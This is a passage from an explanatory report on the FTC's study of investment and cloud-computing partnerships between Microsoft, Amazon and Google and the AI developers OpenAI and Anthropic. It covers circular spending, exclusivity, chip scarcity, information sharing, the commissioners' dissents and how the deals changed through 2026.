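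The two sides disagreed less about chips. Albrecht and Manne accepted that a shortage of AI chips could have a major effect on the cloud, and that having their own chips could help providers secure their position. They saw this as winning customers with a better product, while Weber saw it as a step towards walled gardens. Both could be right. Which effect is larger depends on how much work it takes to move a model from one provider's chips to another's, and neither side gave a figure for that.

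### AI in the November summary

In their November summary, FTC staff listed AI as one of the inquiry's four main areas, which the March blog post had not done.

The passage on AI is four sentences long. The staff themselves stated that generative AI products are "heavily reliant on cloud providers", but they attributed the argument about cloud credits to others, writing that "some argue" this form of investment could lead to lock-in. They did not say how common such investments were or whether any AI developer had become locked in.

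At the end of the summary, the staff asked how cloud providers would respond to a limited supply of specialised AI chips and how the markets for those chips would develop. In March they had mostly asked how AI would affect competition among cloud providers, but by November they were also asking about the influence those providers might have on competition in AI. The contracts that would show what AI developers had promised in return for credits were confidential, and nobody had yet required the companies to produce them.

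## What compelled documents showed about the AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC issued 6(b) orders, which companies must answer, to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The orders required the kind of documents that commenters in 2023 could not supply. They covered three partnerships in which a cloud provider invests in an AI developer that agrees to use its cloud: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The companies sent material until September 2024. On 17 January 2025 the FTC released its staff's findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), with many passages blacked out.

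### What the FTC asked for

The orders had five groups of questions. They asked for:

- the agreements, and each company's strategic reasons for making them
- details of how much influence one partner had over the other's products, prices, staff and board
- senior managers' analyses of how the deal would affect competition
- management documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and competition in cloud computing and AI, including whether the company was willing and able to supply others
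- anything the companies had given other governments on these subjects.

The compelled documents are better evidence than the public comments, because managers wrote much of this material to each other rather than to a regulator. But the five companies that supplied them were all parties to the deals. FTC staff did not collect evidence from rival cloud providers, other AI developers or customers, and wrote that they would need it to judge the effect on competition. Staff made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law.

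To protect trade secrets, staff also removed names and figures and often attributed a term to "at least one" partnership, so readers usually can't tell which partnership that is or whether two worrying terms belong to the same deal.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

Staff compiled these sums from press reports and company announcements:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
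| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The Amazon figures are not directly comparable, because the $8 billion includes a second investment of $4 billion, which Amazon announced in November 2024, while the commitment excludes anything Anthropic promised in connection with that investment.

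Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic is the clearest example of what FTC staff call circular spending. A September 2023 contract required Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, so Amazon gets back as much cash as it invested and in effect trades computing power for its stake.

The stake's cost to Amazon depends on what else it could do with the machines. Suppose the computing costs $2.5 billion to provide. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, Amazon has paid $2.5 billion for an investment worth $4 billion. If other customers were waiting to rent them at the same price, the stake has cost Amazon the full $4 billion in lost revenue, because it would have spent the $2.5 billion either way.

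One provider noted internally that the risk was small because it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The documents suggest that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one company had said publicly that a separate team made its investment decision independently of the cloud contract. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

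For the developer, this arrangement resembles the cloud credits Steven Weber criticised at the 2023 panel but is less restrictive. Anthropic could spend Amazon's cash on salaries and meet its spending commitment later from revenue. A fast-growing developer might have spent that much with Amazon anyway.

### Control, exclusivity and shared resources

The providers received large equity stakes and, in several cases, a share of the developer's revenue. According to press reports, Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carried no voting rights. Some respondents recognised that a provider might eventually buy its partner outright, but others were less receptive to the idea.

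At least one partnership also gave the cloud provider influence by letting its executives advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Several partnerships limited what the developer could do with other clouds. Under at least one, the developer could not release a new model itself before the cloud provider had it, or keep a better version for its own customers. This protects the provider's cloud business, but removes one of the developer's main ways of competing for customers who could buy the same model through the provider.

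The partners also exchanged resources that do not appear in the investment figures:

- Developers got computing at a discount, in some cases much larger than certain advertised discounts. Staff did not ask what other large customers had negotiated, so they could not say whether the partners got special treatment.
- Several providers got access to their partner's models or other core technology, sometimes with rights to sell products based on it.
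- At least one partnership placed employees inside the other company. One respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
- The partners planned chips together, with developers testing the providers' designs and suggesting changes.

### Access to computing power and talent

FTC staff worried that a provider with a stake in one AI developer might limit the computing power it sells to that developer's rivals. Computing power was scarce. In 2023 a provider wrote internally that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. One provider complained in an internal document that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts, which encouraged hoarding. (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.) Microsoft and Amazon told investors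 in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted.

These documents show that small developers were losing out, but not that providers were deliberately holding them back. A company with too few chips will usually prefer customers who commit for years, whether or not it owns a stake in them. The redactions also leave it unclear whether the "few large customers" included the AI partners. Staff did not know whether the provider that had turned startups away in 2023 could serve them by the time of the report.

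The partnerships could also hurt rival cloud providers. If OpenAI and Anthropic have to buy cloud services from their investors, a smaller provider loses two of its largest potential customers and may never grow enough to offer other developers an alternative.

The study produced little evidence that the three partnerships concentrated AI talent in a few firms. Companies wrote that very few people knew how to train large models, and FTC staff asked whether the partnerships might have this effect. But the staff's examples came from other deals, in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the heads of the AI startups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept.

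### The cost of changing provider

Spending commitments and exclusivity terms make it expensive, or a breach of contract, for a developer to move its work to another cloud provider. FTC staff also suspected that developers accept longer commitments when the same negotiation covers investment and scarce chips, but they could not observe what a developer would have agreed to otherwise.

Switching clouds can also require technical work. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that builds on those chips has to change chips when it changes clouds. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's. Engineers who change chips therefore have to rewrite the parts of their code that deal directly with the chip.

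Nobody in the 2023 debate had said how long such a move takes. The staff report comes closest to a figure with OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, which the companies announced in July 2019 and which seems to have been unfinished 17 months later. Staff inferred this from a note attached to one change in OpenAI's public code. The note doesn't show how many people worked on the move or whether it delayed anything, and the move was between clouds rather than types of chip.

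Anthropic had deals with two investors, Amazon and Google, during the study, which is evidence against the strongest version of this concern. It could still have faced high costs in moving work between them.

### Sensitive information

All three providers develop AI models that may compete with their partners'. The documents are most convincing on this point, because several describe providers receiving valuable information and planning to use it.

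At least one provider planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. According to another document, waiting for in-house models to mature would mean missing the chance to develop important technology, and the provider would learn faster by working with a partner. One respondent wrote that providers risked "cloning" their partners' research.

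Providers also learned about their AI partners' businesses. One provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure AI would need. Such information could help a provider design better data centres, which would benefit customers generally, but it could also show the provider which of the developer's products were worth copying.

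Some of this also applies to developers that have no partnership but sell their models through the providers' marketplaces. At least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies' models, and used the results to make business decisions.

Developers agreed to share much of this information, and presumably thought they got enough in return. Staff could not say how large the providers' advantage was because they had not examined what a cloud provider could learn without such a partnership.

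### What the developers gained

The partnerships gave AI developers money and computing power that would have been hard to find elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. He expected that to rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. At least one respondent thought only a few companies could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough computing power to do so.

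Developers also got engineering support, chips better suited to their models, and access to business customers who already used the provider's cloud. At least one developer sought its partner's data for training.

FTC staff replied that these benefits do not remove the concern about lock-in if developers have few providers to choose from. That seems right, but the possibility of lock-in does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic would have been better off without the deals, or that there would have been more competition in AI if they had stayed small.

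The sales channel proved especially valuable. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That share of revenue now depends on companies that Anthropic's stock market filing names as competitors.

### Where the commissioners disagreed

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported publishing the staff report but dissented from Section 5, which sets out the three concerns. Each joined the other's statement.

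Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, valued the report's description of the AI industry and the new public information from company documents. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships. He pointed out that staff had excluded an analysis of the effect on competition from the report's scope. He therefore called Section 5 speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it "with tremendous skepticism".

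Ferguson thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to prevent them from protecting that dominance by controlling AI developers. He also warned that heavy regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections to Section 5. She thought the rest of the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant role in shaping AI. She also suggested that future work examine whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

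The criticism is fair when applied to Section 5's speculative predictions, but the section also contains some of the study's best evidence, including documents about startups that could not get chips and about cloud providers learning from their AI partners.

### How the study grew out of the 2023 inquiry

The staff report cites public comments from the 2023 inquiry that raised concerns about egress fees, which staff thought might also matter to an AI developer leaving a partnership. To show how much startups rely on the cloud, it also cites a comment to the inquiry from Engine, a startup group whose survey found no startup running its own hosting infrastructure.

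However, staff gave a different motive for the study: they wanted to fill gaps in what the public knew about the billions of dollars in investments and cloud commitments that press reports had described in late 2023. By this account, the large deals of 2023 prompted the orders, and the cloud inquiry was background.

The FTC staff blog post that accompanied the report connects the 2023 inquiry to the study more openly than the report does. It lists the March 2023 request and the May panel among the events where people discussed the relationships between cloud providers and AI developers, and says that concerns about the partnerships led to the study. It also lists an FTC technology summit, but that took place on 25 January 2024, the day the agency announced the orders, so it almost certainly did not prompt them.

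Both accounts can be true, because the inquiry had already identified cloud credits and chip shortages as possible problems, and the deals gave the FTC specific contracts to examine. But the blog post still listed the effects of egress fees, committed spending and cloud credits as questions for future work.

### The partnerships by late 2026

OpenAI is no longer tied to one cloud provider. It committed in October 2025 to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure, according to Marketing Edge, but it also had a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI expanded the Amazon agreement by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI also had a deal with Google's cloud.

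Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with OpenAI on 27 April. OpenAI may now offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. New OpenAI products still generally go to Azure first, Microsoft remains a major shareholder, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Amazon also gained the exclusive right among outside clouds to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

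Anthropic now has large contracts with all three providers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum sums it has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity:

| Provider | Minimum spending | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

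Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year, nearly fourteen times the $0.8 billion a year in the 2023 contract. Anthropic can, however, cancel any part of the Microsoft deal for which Microsoft fails to deliver capacity.

Whether these minimums restrict Anthropic depends on its growth. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $39 billion. Almost $70 billion of its commitments to all suppliers fall due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic may need everything it has promised to buy if demand keeps growing quickly, but if growth slows, it will owe money for machines it doesn't need and have little left to spend with a cheaper provider.

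Amazon's investment in Anthropic had grown to $18 billion by June 2026, with another $15 billion available under a financing facility, EconoTimes reports. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, that financing becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, which ties the money to the cloud more directly than the first $4 billion. Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public. Fortune (2026) also lists Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among Anthropic's backers.

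So neither of the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ended up confined to a single cloud provider, as Weber had feared startups might be. Both are still heavily committed to the same three companies, though those companies account for only 31% of the $895 billion in computing and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed for. OpenAI and Anthropic also have the most bargaining power of any developers, so their freedom to use several clouds is weak evidence of what a small startup can negotiate.

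### What the FTC did next

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new administration to build on the report because the Republican commissioners had also called for tougher enforcement against large technology companies. Ferguson soon became chairman, but there is no public evidence that the report shaped the AI part of the FTC's Microsoft investigation, which was already under way.

The agency's other AI work has moved towards consumer protection. It used 6(b) orders again to study chatbots, and Ferguson expected the study to inform both legislation and enforcement, according to Miller and Swift's *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (2026). In September 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers their technology may pose to consumers, not over their deals with cloud providers,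 according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).
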